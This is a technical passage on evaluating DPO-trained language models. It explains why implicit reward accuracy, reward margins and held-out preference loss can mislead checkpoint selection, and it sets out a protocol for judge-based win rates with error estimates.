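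| Checkpoint | Implicit reward accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 46% |
| 5 | 70% | 38% |

The correlation between accuracy and win rate is 0.96 over the first three checkpoints but 0.02 over all five, because accuracy keeps rising after the win rate has peaked. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy would select the worst model in the table. The early correlation is hard to use because accuracy alone doesn't show that the win rate peaks at the third checkpoint.

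### Ranking accuracy before and after DPO

Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that real runs follow this pattern, at least for ranking accuracy. They first measured how well existing models rank preference pairs, using samples of 1,000 examples from several datasets. The models included Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and the DPO versions of Zephyr 7B and Tülu 2 7B. Most of the preference-tuned models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets such as Anthropic's dialogues, UltraFeedback and Stanford Human Preferences.

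The UltraFeedback figures are not comparable with the others because that dataset has four answers per prompt, and an example counted as correct only if the model ranked all four correctly. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time, compared with 50% for a pair.

They also estimated the ranking accuracy that perfect training would produce. As calculated earlier, an 80% preference has an ideal gap of 13.9 nats at a beta of 0.1 and 2.8 nats at 0.5. The worked pair above needs a gap of more than 10 nats to correct its ranking, so at a beta of 0.5 even perfect training would leave the ranking wrong.

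Calculating this ideal requires knowing how many labellers preferred each answer, so Chen and colleagues used validation data from AlpacaFarm. They repeated the calculation for a range of betas, and the last column gives the median.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | With length-normalised probabilities | Median ideal accuracy, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 53% | 99% |
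| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% |

Accuracies below 50% are more likely due to answer length than to the models having learned the wrong preferences. Preferred answers tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. Normalising for length brings all four models slightly above chance, but still well short of the ideal accuracy. People use these models despite their low accuracies, which is a reason not to treat ranking accuracy as a quality score.

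#### How rarely DPO corrects a ranking

Chen and colleagues studied how rankings change during DPO training on Anthropic's dialogues. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with three random seeds each, tracking 1,000 training pairs and grouping them by whether the reference model and the current model ranked them correctly.

In the main Pythia run, training steadily lowered the loss and widened most margins. But by the time the validation loss reached its minimum, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, after the validation loss had started to rise. The reference model had already correctly ranked most of the pairs that the trained model ranked correctly.

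The worked pair shows why. Its ranking becomes correct once the gap passes 10 nats, the reference model's initial error. At a beta of 0.1, the pair's loss is then 0.31, less than half its starting value of 0.69. If the reference model had favoured the rejected answer by 50 nats, the loss would have to fall to 0.007 before the ranking changed. The average loss over a dataset can fall a long way while the loss on pairs like this stays too high to correct their ranking. Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to correct had substantially longer answers than the easy ones, which fits this explanation because small differences per token add up over a long answer.

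These results concern rankings on the training data. DPO may still have improved the model, but any improvement came mostly from something other than changing which answer in each pair the model ranks higher.

#### When ranking accuracy follows the win rate

Chen and colleagues then compared ranking accuracy with win rate at several checkpoints from one epoch of DPO on Pythia 2.8B. At each checkpoint, the model answered 500 prompts and GPT-4 judged the answers using the AlpacaEval procedure.

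While the weights were close to the reference model's, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising modestly but the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling, so the drop in win rate was not overfitting in the usual sense.

In another experiment, they trained nine models, each with the reference model's contribution to the loss multiplied by a different factor between 0 and 2. A factor of 1 gives standard DPO. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when the factor was high, giving the reference model more influence.

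Widening margins too far may damage the model's general ability to write, which it acquired mainly in pretraining. Accuracy on the preference pairs measures whether the model can tell two given answers apart, and it becomes a worse guide to what the model will write itself as the model moves away from its reference.

All the training used one preference dataset, the win-rate prompts came from the training set, and a win rate from 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The experiment measured distance in weights, so it doesn't show the KL divergence at which the relationship breaks down. It also didn't test implicit reward accuracy, although the same mechanism should apply to it. Still, a rise followed by a fall within a single run fits well with the hump in the 2024 sweep, where pooling models from both sides of the peak would hide an early correlation.

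### More accurate models that lose

Recent work has produced a sharper contrast between accuracy and quality by changing the training loss. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback with standard DPO and five variants in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. Two of the variants, called DPO-PoP, use labels showing which of two preferences is stronger, and their loss pushes the stronger preference's margin above the weaker one's.

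The two PoP variants differ in how they sample these comparisons. In the iterative version, every preference appears equally often as the stronger member of a comparison. The random version samples preferences at random, so strong ones appear as the stronger member more often. Chittepu and colleagues measured each variant's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, averaged over six seeds. They also used a separate reward model, UltraRM, to judge each variant's answers against those of standard DPO.

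| Training loss | Held-out accuracy | Win rate against standard DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 71.2% | – |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Margin set by the score difference | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Loss weighted by the score difference | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The iterative version's implicit reward accuracy was almost 9 points higher than the random version's, but its win rate was 4.6 points lower. The random version had the highest win rate, although its accuracy was no higher than standard DPO's. It also did better on AlpacaEval 2, with a length-controlled win rate of 14.2% against 12.3%, but each figure has an uncertainty of about one point, so that difference is less reliable.

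The iterative version ranked more of the weak preferences correctly but fewer of the strong ones. Accuracy gives every pair the same weight, whether its answers are nearly equal or one is far better. Suppose a test set has 800 weak preferences and 200 strong ones. If a model improves from 68% to 80% on the weak ones and drops from 84% to 76% on the strong ones, its overall accuracy rises from 71% to 79%, even though it has become worse at the choices that matter most to users. The labels on weak preferences are also the most likely to be noise.

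A smaller experiment, with 5,000 preferences and strength labels from GPT-4.1-mini, gave a similar result. Weighting the loss by the score difference produced the highest accuracy (64.0%) but the lowest win rate against standard DPO (50.7%). The random PoP version had an accuracy of 63.0% and a win rate of 62.2%.

These experiments compare finished models trained with different losses, so they don't quite match the choice facing someone with a single DPO run. The judge is also imperfect, since UltraRM agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of 512 prompts. But the accuracy difference was large and results were very similar across seeds, which is strong evidence against assuming that a model that classifies preferences more accurately will write better answers.

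Accuracy also depends heavily on which pairs make up the test, so an accuracy figure means little without a description of them. The iterative version was 5 points more accurate than the random one on the chat section of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and almost 7 points less accurate on the reasoning section. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, included the implicit reward of the 8B DPO model from Tülu 3. It was correct on 55.4% of pairs, little better than chance, while a dedicated reward model of similar size was correct on 70.0%.

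### Reward margins at different betas

Implicit reward accuracy can at least be compared across betas, because multiplying the gap between the chosen and rejected log-ratios by a positive beta does not change its sign. *RMGAP* leaves beta out of its implicit reward, which does not affect the accuracy. Reward margins are not directly comparable, because they scale with beta. A gap of 10 nats, for example, is logged as a margin of 0.1 at a beta of 0.01 and 5 at a beta of 0.5.

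Six days after reporting the model that produced slashes and asterisks, BramVanroy published a search over betas of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, along with two learning rates and four batch sizes. A beta of 0.5 seemed best, partly because its reward margins were markedly higher than at any other beta. But logged margins are multiplied by beta, so 0.5 would be expected to have the highest margins even if all the models were equally good. Early in training, Adam changes the models at nearly the same speed whatever the beta, so the logged margin at 0.5 would be about 50 times the margin at 0.01.

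BramVanroy later withdrew the choice. At a beta of 0.5, the preferred answers had lower log-probabilities than the rejected ones despite the high margins, and reading the outputs suggested that 0.1 gave a good model. Comparing log-probabilities checks which answers the model ranks higher, but it has its own bias. Suppose the rejected answers are 20 nats ahead under the reference model. A run at 0.5 that shifts the difference by 10 nats towards the preferred answers has a margin of 5, but the rejected answers are still ahead. A run at 0.1 that shifts it by 30 nats has a margin of only 3, but the preferred answers are now ahead. Margins therefore tend to favour the higher beta, while log-probabilities tend to favour the run that has moved further from the reference model. Neither measures the text the models write, so reading the outputs was the better reason for changing the decision.

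A user in the Hugging Face forum thread *DPOConfig* found that changing beta changed the reward plots, but saw no significant change in the models' outputs. The user had selected a supervised fine-tuning loss, which does not contain beta, in software built for DPO. The plots changed because the software still multiplied the log-ratios by beta before logging them.

Dividing a logged margin by its beta gives the gap in nats, which can be compared across runs on the same pairs. A wider gap means that a run has separated the chosen and rejected answers further, not that its result is better, and beyond some point a wider gap is associated with worse text.

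### Papers that still select on these metrics

Some researchers still choose checkpoints by accuracy. In the 2026 revision of *Data Valuation for LLM Fine-Tuning*, Tamine, Sakhi and Heymann (2025) train small language models with IPO and DPO on separate sources of preference data. They train for at most three epochs and select a checkpoint for each source using a held-out quarter of its training pool.

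Their criterion divides each answer's log-probability by its length and measures the share of pairs in which training has moved the preferred answer up relative to the rejected one. If two checkpoints tie, the choice depends on the improvement in preference accuracy over the reference model, then on the average margin. Length normalisation stops a long answer from dominating just because it has more tokens, but it can also reverse the sign of a margin, as in the earlier example with answers of 300 and 150 tokens.

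Tamine and colleagues explain what the criterion measures but do not argue that it selects the model that writes the best answers. They have little need to, because they use the trained models to score fixed answers, and in the main application the models choose among 16 answers that the original model has already written. A measure of how well a model ranks given answers is reasonable for that task, but it would be a much weaker basis for choosing a chatbot, which has to write its own answers.

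Studies with other aims also use accuracy to select checkpoints. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) selects its DPO checkpoint on validation preference accuracy. It also records how closely the model's internal similarities match human ones, but doesn't use that measure to choose the DPO checkpoint. If the selected checkpoint is past the peak in quality, a comparison with another method may understate what DPO can do.

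*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) selects the checkpoint with the widest reward margin, but in a different setting, where each iteration trains on newly generated pairs. As training continues, the model's answers to a prompt become so similar that the preferred and rejected ones are almost indistinguishable, and accuracy collapses. The selected checkpoint comes before this loss of variety. Comparing margins is valid here because beta is fixed, and the fall in accuracy reflects the model's own answers. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs that other models wrote has neither advantage.

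Letting accuracy end a run automatically is also risky. *Don't stop me now* (2026) studied ordinary classification, where accuracy may be the actual goal. On a standard set of datasets, ending training once a validation measure stopped improving generally led to larger shortfalls than continuing to train and then choosing among all the checkpoints. The difference was especially clear when the stopping signal was the target measure itself. For DPO, where accuracy isn't the target, it is safer to finish the planned run and keep the checkpoints.

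### Using the metrics to find faults

Training metrics can reveal faults early, often within the first hundred steps and before anyone pays for judge evaluations. The table lists patterns to look for.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Every margin stays at exactly 0 and the loss at 0.693 | The weights are not changing, or the trained model is also serving as the reference | Whether saved weights differ, and whether the reference model is a frozen copy |
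| Margins are well away from 0 before the first update | The reference is not the model that training started from, or the two receive different text | Model versions, prompt formatting and dropout |
| Training accuracy rises while held-out accuracy falls well below 50% | Someone has swapped the labels in one of the two sets | A few dozen pairs from each set |
| Training accuracy approaches 100% while held-out accuracy stays near 50% | The model is memorising pairs, or the labels are close to random | Duplicates, label quality and the number of epochs |
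| Both accuracies approach 100% almost at once | A superficial feature separates the answers | Opening words, length, formatting and the source of each answer |

Swapped labels are easy to miss when the training and held-out sets share the mistake, because the model learns the reversed preference and held-out accuracy rises as it would with correct labels. Reading 50 pairs before training, or asking a judge to label them without seeing the original labels, will usually expose the error.

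At 70% accuracy, 500 held-out pairs give a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a one-point lead may be noise and deserves little attention. Disagreement among labellers also limits the accuracy a model can reach. If each label comes from one person and people agree with the majority 75% of the time, a model that always matched the majority preference would score only about 75%.

The preferred answer's implicit reward is worth watching alongside accuracy. Win rates in the 2024 sweep at first improved as this reward fell, so a negative value is not a fault in itself. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if SFT trained the reference model on the preferred answers, the average log-ratio on those answers is roughly the negative of the KL divergence between the two models, averaged over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's. For example, an average reward of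 −1.2 at a beta of 0.1 corresponds to a divergence of about 12 nats.

This estimate requires no newly generated text. Win rate rose and then fell when plotted against its square root, much as it did with the usual KL divergence. A practitioner can use the estimate to choose the first checkpoints to judge, so that they cover a range of distances from the reference model. If the estimate suddenly starts rising faster, that is a reason to sample some answers and read them immediately, regardless of the accuracy curve.

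## Held-out preference loss as a stopping signal

Early stopping is a standard remedy for overfitting. A developer sets some data aside, measures the loss on it during training and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest value. This takes little compute in DPO, because measuring the preference loss on held-out pairs doesn't require generating text. But the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss often doesn't produce the best answers, and judging the saved checkpoints directly takes fewer resources than people sometimes claim.

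### The argument for stopping at the minimum

The argument for stopping training where held-out loss is lowest is that this loss measures generalisation, meaning how well the model's learning carries over to pairs it did not train on. The argument depends on the assumption that a model which generalises better to new pairs also writes better answers.

The conclusion also assumes, though people rarely say so, that the loss and the quality of the answers stop improving at about the same point in training. Two measures can improve together for most of a run and still reach their best values at different checkpoints.

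### Generalisation and overconfidence

Held-out loss measures generalisation to new pairs, since a model can't lower it by memorising the training data. But it also depends on how wide the margins are, and therefore on beta.

Suppose a model orders 70% of the held-out pairs correctly, and the gap between the two log-ratios is $g$ nats on every pair, in the right direction or the wrong one. The average loss is

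$$0.7\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-\beta g}\big) + 0.3\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\beta g}\big),$$

which is lowest when $\beta g = \log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. That is a gap of 8.5 nats at a beta of 0.1 and 85 nats at 0.01. Beyond that gap, the growing cost of the wrongly ordered pairs outweighs the savings on the others. The table applies the formula to four checkpoints with steadily wider gaps.

| Gap | Pairs ordered correctly | Held-out loss at beta 0.1 | Held-out loss at beta 0.01 |
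|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nats | 70% | 0.633 | 0.685 |
| 8 nats | 70% | 0.611 | 0.678 |
| 16 nats | 70% | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| 32 nats | 70% | 1.000 | 0.642 |

Both loss columns score the same four models, whose answers are unchanged, but changing beta moves the lowest loss from the second checkpoint to the fourth. In a real run, beta also affects training, so the curves would differ in other ways. Still, a rising held-out loss may only mean that the margins have become too wide for the model's accuracy at that beta.

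The same problem occurs in ordinary classification. *Don't stop me now* cites earlier findings that extremely large losses on a few examples can make validation loss rise while accuracy holds steady or improves. It also cites work that separates a classifier's validation loss into calibration error (the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy) and errors in telling the classes apart.

A practitioner can make a similar separation in DPO by dividing the logged margins by beta and finding the multiplier that minimises each checkpoint's held-out loss. All four checkpoints in the table would then have a held-out loss of 0.611. This removes the dependence on beta and takes almost no extra computation, but the result still covers only the answers in the held-out pairs.

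### Equal loss, very different answers

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the gap between preference pairs and generated text with one prompt and three possible answers, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. In the data, $y_1$ beats $y_2$ in one comparison and loses to it in the other. If the reference model gives each answer a probability of one third, the average loss is lowest whenever the trained model makes $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally likely. The probability of $y_3$ does not appear in the loss.

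| Model | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | Average loss | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Avoids $y_3$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.41 |
| Favours $y_3$ | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.693 | 1.04 |

A language model can only approach the values in the second row, because it never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. For the last row, the paper uses probabilities of 0, 0 and 1, which would leave the log-ratios of $y_1$ and $y_2$ undefined. Small positive probabilities avoid this.

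One of these models almost never writes $y_3$ and another writes it 99% of the time, yet both reach the exact minimum of the loss. If $y_3$ is gibberish, the second model is bad, but further training on the same pairs would not correct it. A larger held-out set would not reveal the problem either if the new pairs also compared $y_1$ with $y_2$ and the labels split evenly. Only comparisons that include $y_3$ could reveal it, and no held-out set can cover more than a tiny share of the answers a language model might write.

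From the second row to the third, the log-probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ both fall by 4.6 nats, so the gap between them stays at zero. The lost probability goes to $y_3$. The general proof likewise changes the log-probabilities of the answers in the data without altering any gap that the loss measures, then adjusts the probabilities of answers outside the data so that the total is 1.

Real DPO runs often lower the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses, and the held-out loss can be the same whether the lost probability moves to better answers or worse ones.

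### A lower loss with a lower win rate

*Preference learning made easy* proves that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate, for two reasons. First, the loss is computed on pairs from a fixed dataset, while the win rate depends on what the model writes. Second, the loss measures how closely the margin matches the log-odds of the preference, while the win rate measures how often the model's answers win. Better data would not remove this second difference, even if every pair contained a fresh answer from the current model and the exact probability that people prefer it.

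A counterexample with three possible answers, A, B and C, illustrates the second reason. People prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and A to C 93% of the time. Each comparison pairs an answer from the trained model with one from the reference model, and beta is 1.

| Model | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate against reference | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 50% | 0 |
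| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Model 2 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 70.8% | 0.86 |

A beats the reference model's answers 87% of the time, B 50% and C 41%. Weighting these figures by each model's probabilities gives the win rates in the table. (The last win rate is given as 0.70 in the paper.) Model 2 writes A slightly less often than model 1 but almost never writes C, the weakest answer. Model 1 has the lower loss, even though its win rate is lower and it has moved further from the reference model.

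The comparison between B and C explains much of this result, because the loss there penalises an overconfident correct preference more heavily than a milder mistaken one. The true log-odds in favour of B are only 0.41. Model 2 correctly favours B, but its margin of 3.5 is far too large, and its average loss is 1.44. Model 1 wrongly favours C by a margin of 1.8, but its average loss is only 1.22. Model 2 also repeats the reference model's answer more often, and each of these ties adds a loss of 0.69 whatever the model has learned.

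The win rates differ by only 1.5 points, but the disagreement can be much larger. In another example with the same preferences, the paper compares a model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 with one that gives them 0.8, 0.001 and 0.199. The first has the lower loss, but recalculating the win rates from these probabilities gives 51% for the first and 78% for the second. (The paper prints 54% and 67%, which have the same order.)

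Constructed examples prove that lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate, but they can't measure how often the two disagree in real training. In the 2024 sweep, DPO's training loss had no strong relationship with win rate either. This weak link doesn't appear in all preference training. *Preference learning made easy* found that lower training loss tended to go with a higher test win rate across its reinforcement learning runs on Pythia 2.8B, which optimised forms of win rate on answers that the model generated during training.

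### The loss minimum and the win-rate peak in real runs

In Chen and colleagues' Pythia run, the win rate fell while the loss on test pairs was still falling, so stopping at the minimum loss would have been too late. Barla and colleagues also found a mismatch in larger and more recent models.

The experiments applied DPO to SFT versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Zephyr 7B and Mistral 7B, and also included Yi 34B. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored four answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and one of the other three became the rejected one. Training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The adapters increased the parameter count by about 0.5% to 1.5%.

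| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Beta | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 |
| Batch size | 64 |
| Adapter rank | 16 |
| Checkpoints judged | One per epoch |
| Prompts | 805, from AlpacaEval 2 |
| Judge | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
| Opponent | The model before preference training |

DPO's win rate rose over the first few epochs and then dropped significantly, whichever model training started from. Selecting the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss would generally have missed the one with the highest win rate, and higher held-out losses were associated with better win rates.

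Overconfidence could account for some of this. In the earlier calculation, the held-out loss at a beta of 0.1 began to rise once the typical gap passed 8.5 nats, but there is no reason to expect answers to start getting worse at the same gap. Barla and colleagues did not test this explanation. Testing it would require measuring calibration separately from ranking at each checkpoint.

The experiments used one random seed, one beta and one learning rate. A higher beta or a smaller learning rate might have moved the loss minimum, the win-rate peak or both, so the results don't show how large the mismatch would be in a well-tuned run. One checkpoint per epoch is also coarse, with more than 900 updates between checkpoints. But the mismatch occurred with common choices, a beta of 0.1 and the UltraFeedback data, and it doesn't have to occur at every setting to make the loss minimum unsafe as a default.

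### An ensemble in place of a stopping point

Barla and colleagues propose PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization), which aims to make the stopping point matter less. It splits the preference pairs into separate parts and trains one adapter on each, using a slightly modified DPO loss. To generate text, PEPO takes the lowest probability any adapter gives each possible next token, then rescales these values to sum to 1.

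Suppose two adapters give three tokens probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Taking the lower value for each token gives (0.5, 0.1, 0.1), which rescales to about (0.71, 0.14, 0.14). A token stays unlikely if only one adapter gives it a high probability, which guards against errors that come from one part of the data.

The theory behind PEPO measures how well the data cover the answers a model might write. For a single prompt, it squares the model's probability for each answer, divides by the probability that the data contain that answer, and sums the results. A higher score means worse coverage. In the $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ example, suppose the data distribution were (0.495, 0.495, 0.01). The model that rarely writes $y_3$ would score about 1, while the one that usually writes it would score about 98. Guarantees for DPO depend on the worst score of any possible model. PEPO's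 guarantee depends only on the score of the model it is compared with, so PEPO can compete with any well-covered model even when the data contain little information about other answers.

The proof assumes a finite table of prompts and answers. For one prompt and three answers, its formula requires an ensemble of 19 adapters for 95% confidence, whereas Barla and colleagues trained two to four. Support for the practical version therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

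In those experiments, PEPO used three adapters for the Llama model and two for the 7B models, and its win rate rose and then levelled off. The table compares it with two other methods designed to limit overoptimisation, each at its best epoch. Chi-squared preference optimisation (χ²PO) uses a stronger divergence penalty, and SFT+DPO adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss.

| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | SFT+DPO |
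|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The gains are several times the standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points. But the flat curves are weaker evidence that PEPO avoids overoptimisation, because each adapter trains on only a share of the pairs. With three adapters, each gets a third as many updates per epoch as a model trained with DPO. Some of the stability may come from this shorter training, and comparing the methods at equal numbers of updates would help to separate its effect from that of PEPO itself.

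PEPO also has practical drawbacks. Every adapter has to run for each generated token, and the result is not a single set of weights that a developer could train further. The number of adapters also needs tuning, since adding more lowered the win rates of the Zephyr and Mistral models. PEPO may be a better training method for some uses, but developers still need to compare candidates by the answers they generate.

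### Monitoring the win rate

Barla and colleagues judged a checkpoint after every epoch, which undermines one of their reasons for rejecting early stopping, that the win rate is impossible to monitor during training.

For an 8B model, generating and judging the answers took about 30 minutes on one GH200 GPU, while an epoch of training without an ensemble took about 3.6 hours. One evaluation per epoch would add about 14% to the running time. On an A100, an older GPU, the evaluation took about 1.25 hours, or about a third of the 3.6 hours. Both evaluation times are for PEPO's token-by-token method, and a single DPO model generates answers faster.

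The claim does hold in a narrower sense, because the win rate, unlike the training loss, is not available at every step. Judging a checkpoint every 50 steps would take about 19 evaluations per epoch, or more than nine hours at 30 minutes each. Human judges would take even longer.

But a practitioner can save checkpoints during training and measure win rates for only a few of them after the run ends. Judging four checkpoints takes about two hours, roughly the time saved by stopping a 3.6-hour epoch a little before halfway. Using fewer prompts would shorten the judging but make the win rates noisier.

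### Choosing a checkpoint and ending a run

*Don't stop me now* provides a useful comparison from classification, where model quality is easier to measure. It trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a larger network, ResNet-50, on two image datasets. At each epoch, it recorded several validation losses and the metric that mattered for the task, such as accuracy.

The study let every run finish and then used these measures to pick the checkpoint with the best validation value. It also simulated patience-based early stopping, which ends a run after 20 epochs without improvement and keeps the best checkpoint up to then. In both cases, it calculated how far the chosen checkpoint fell short of the best test result in the full run.

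The table shows the 95th percentile of that shortfall for networks trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. The macro-F1 score gives rare and common classes equal weight.

| Data and target metric | Finish, then choose by loss | Finish, then choose by target metric | Stop early by loss | Stop early by target metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, accuracy | 18.3% | 1.8% | 18.3% | 3.0% |
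| Images, macro-F1 | 21.0% | 2.1% | 21.0% | 2.1% |
| Tabular, accuracy | 12.5% | 10.4% | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | 31.2% | 17.1% | 33.5% | 43.4% |

The full study covered 18 combinations of data type, training loss and target metric. Choosing a checkpoint by the target metric after training had finished gave the smallest or joint-smallest shortfall in 13 of them. Using the metric to decide when to stop as well reduced that number to two. A measure that ranks checkpoints well can still be a poor stopping signal, because a temporary plateau may end the run before a better checkpoint appears.

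Choosing a checkpoint by C-Loss, an alternative validation loss, often worked about as well as choosing by the target metric. On the image networks trained with cross-entropy, choosing by C-Loss after the full run reduced the accuracy shortfall to 1.6%. Unlike cross-entropy, C-Loss limits how much a single confident mistake can add to the loss, so this result fits the explanation that a few very confident errors can distort validation loss. The DPO loss is a form of cross-entropy on pairs, so it has the same weakness.

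The study included no transformers or language tasks, so its percentages can't be used to estimate the shortfall in DPO. It still gives a reason to doubt early stopping by preference loss. Selecting a classifier checkpoint by loss could noticeably reduce accuracy, even though both metrics are computed from the same predictions on the same examples. There is less reason to expect preference loss and win rate to agree in DPO, because preference loss is computed on fixed answers and win rate on newly generated ones.

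Using a judge's win rate to end a run automatically would also be risky, because a win rate measured on a few hundred prompts can dip by chance while the model is still improving.

### Remaining uses of the loss

Held-out loss is still worth logging. When read alongside held-out accuracy, it can help distinguish several problems.

| Held-out loss | Held-out accuracy | Likely meaning | Next step |
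|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Steady | Margins are growing faster than the accuracy justifies | Measure KL divergence and read some answers |
| Rising | Falling | The model is getting worse at ordering new pairs | Check for memorisation and judge earlier checkpoints |
| Falling | Steady | Margins are becoming better calibrated | Continue, but judge the answers as usual |
| Jumps suddenly | Any | A training fault or a change in the data | Inspect the learning rate and recent batches |

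A held-out loss above 0.693 deserves attention because a model with no preference between the answers would have a lower loss. The model may still order most pairs correctly, as the earlier checkpoint did with 70% accuracy and a loss of 1.000.

The loss also helps check that training is reproducible. Two runs with the same data, beta and settings should have similar loss curves, and a run resumed from a checkpoint should start near the loss it had when the checkpoint was saved. A large difference suggests a fault such as the wrong reference model or a missing optimiser state.

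Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss is more reasonable when the model will only score existing answers, as in Tamine and colleagues' work, provided the test pairs resemble those answers.

For a model that will write its own answers, the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss is best treated as one of several candidates. Judging it alongside an earlier and a later checkpoint takes about an hour and a half at the speeds Barla and colleagues report. If the later checkpoint clearly wins, the rise in loss was not a reason to stop. If the earlier one clearly wins, the answers were already getting worse while the loss was still falling.

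## Measuring quality with a judge on held-out prompts

A judge evaluates answers that the candidate model generates. The main weakness of implicit reward accuracy and preference loss is that they leave these answers out. In the earlier example, the model put 70% of its probability on an answer missing from the data, so that answer would make up about 70% of the samples a judge evaluates.

*Preference learning made easy* formalises the argument with two requirements for any measure of quality. For a fixed prompt and pair of answers, the measure must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's answer. Across prompts and answers, it must weight each one by how often it occurs. Only win rate and variants that first apply an increasing function to the preference probability meet both requirements. Accuracy and loss on a fixed dataset fail the second because they count answers the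 model may almost never write.

The proof concerns people's true preferences. A judge only estimates them, so its win rate contains both random error and bias.

### The protocol

The held-out prompts should resemble what users will send and should not appear in the preference pairs or the SFT data. The split has to be by prompt rather than by pair. UltraFeedback has four answers to each prompt, so splitting its pairs at random could put the same prompt on both sides. Dialogues have to be split by conversation, because the prompt for a later turn includes the earlier turns.

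Every candidate needs the same temperature, length limit, system prompt and chat format, preferably those planned for deployment. Published settings differ widely. Rafailov and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 with a maximum length of 512, while *RainbowPO* (2024) used a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.1 (which restricts sampling to the likeliest tokens) and up to 4,096 new tokens. A low temperature or top-p could hide problems in a low-beta model's less likely answers, and a tight length limit could cut off answers from a model that has become wordy.

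The judge should compare every candidate's answers with the same saved answers from one opponent model. The reference model is a natural opponent, since a win rate below 50% then means that DPO has made the model worse. A much stronger opponent makes candidates hard to distinguish because all their win rates are low. On AlpacaEval 2, for example, where the opponent is GPT-4 Turbo, the small model Alpaca 7B wins only 2.6% of comparisons.

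Many judges favour answers in one position, either first or second. Suppose a judge picks the first answer on 20 prompts out of 100 regardless of content. If the candidate's answer always comes first, it wins all 20. If the order is random, it wins about 10 of them, varying by chance. Judging each pair in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties, worth half a win each, gives it exactly 10 but takes twice as many judge calls.

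A tie should count as half a win. With 45 wins, 15 ties and 40 losses, the win rate is then 52.5%. It would be 52.9% if ties were dropped and 45% if they counted as losses, so using different rules for different candidates could easily outweigh a real difference between them.

The record should include the judge's exact version and full instruction. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, name theirs as gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, not just GPT-4. Hosted models can also become unavailable. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had to switch from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.0 for a late experiment in *Preference Leakage* for this reason. Saving every candidate's answers makes it possible to judge them all again with a new model.

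### The standard error of a win rate

For a win rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side.

| Prompts | Standard error at 50% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.1 points | ±6.1 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 points |
| 805 | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | ±2.2 points |

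Halving the error takes four times as many prompts. The formula assumes that every score is 0 or 1, so it slightly overstates the error when ties are scored 0.5. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends dividing the standard deviation of the actual scores by $\sqrt{n}$ instead.

Judging both orders doesn't double $n$, since both verdicts concern the same two answers. Related prompts also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping made the standard error three times as large. An estimate from 500 prompts drawn from 50 documents may therefore be much less precise than the table suggests.

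Part of the error comes from the choice of prompts and part from the randomness of the sampled answers. Generating several answers per prompt and averaging their scores reduces only the second part. Miller gives a simple example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but adding more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds. For the same number of judgements, new prompts reduce the error at least as much as extra answers do, so extra answers are mainly useful when prompts are scarce.

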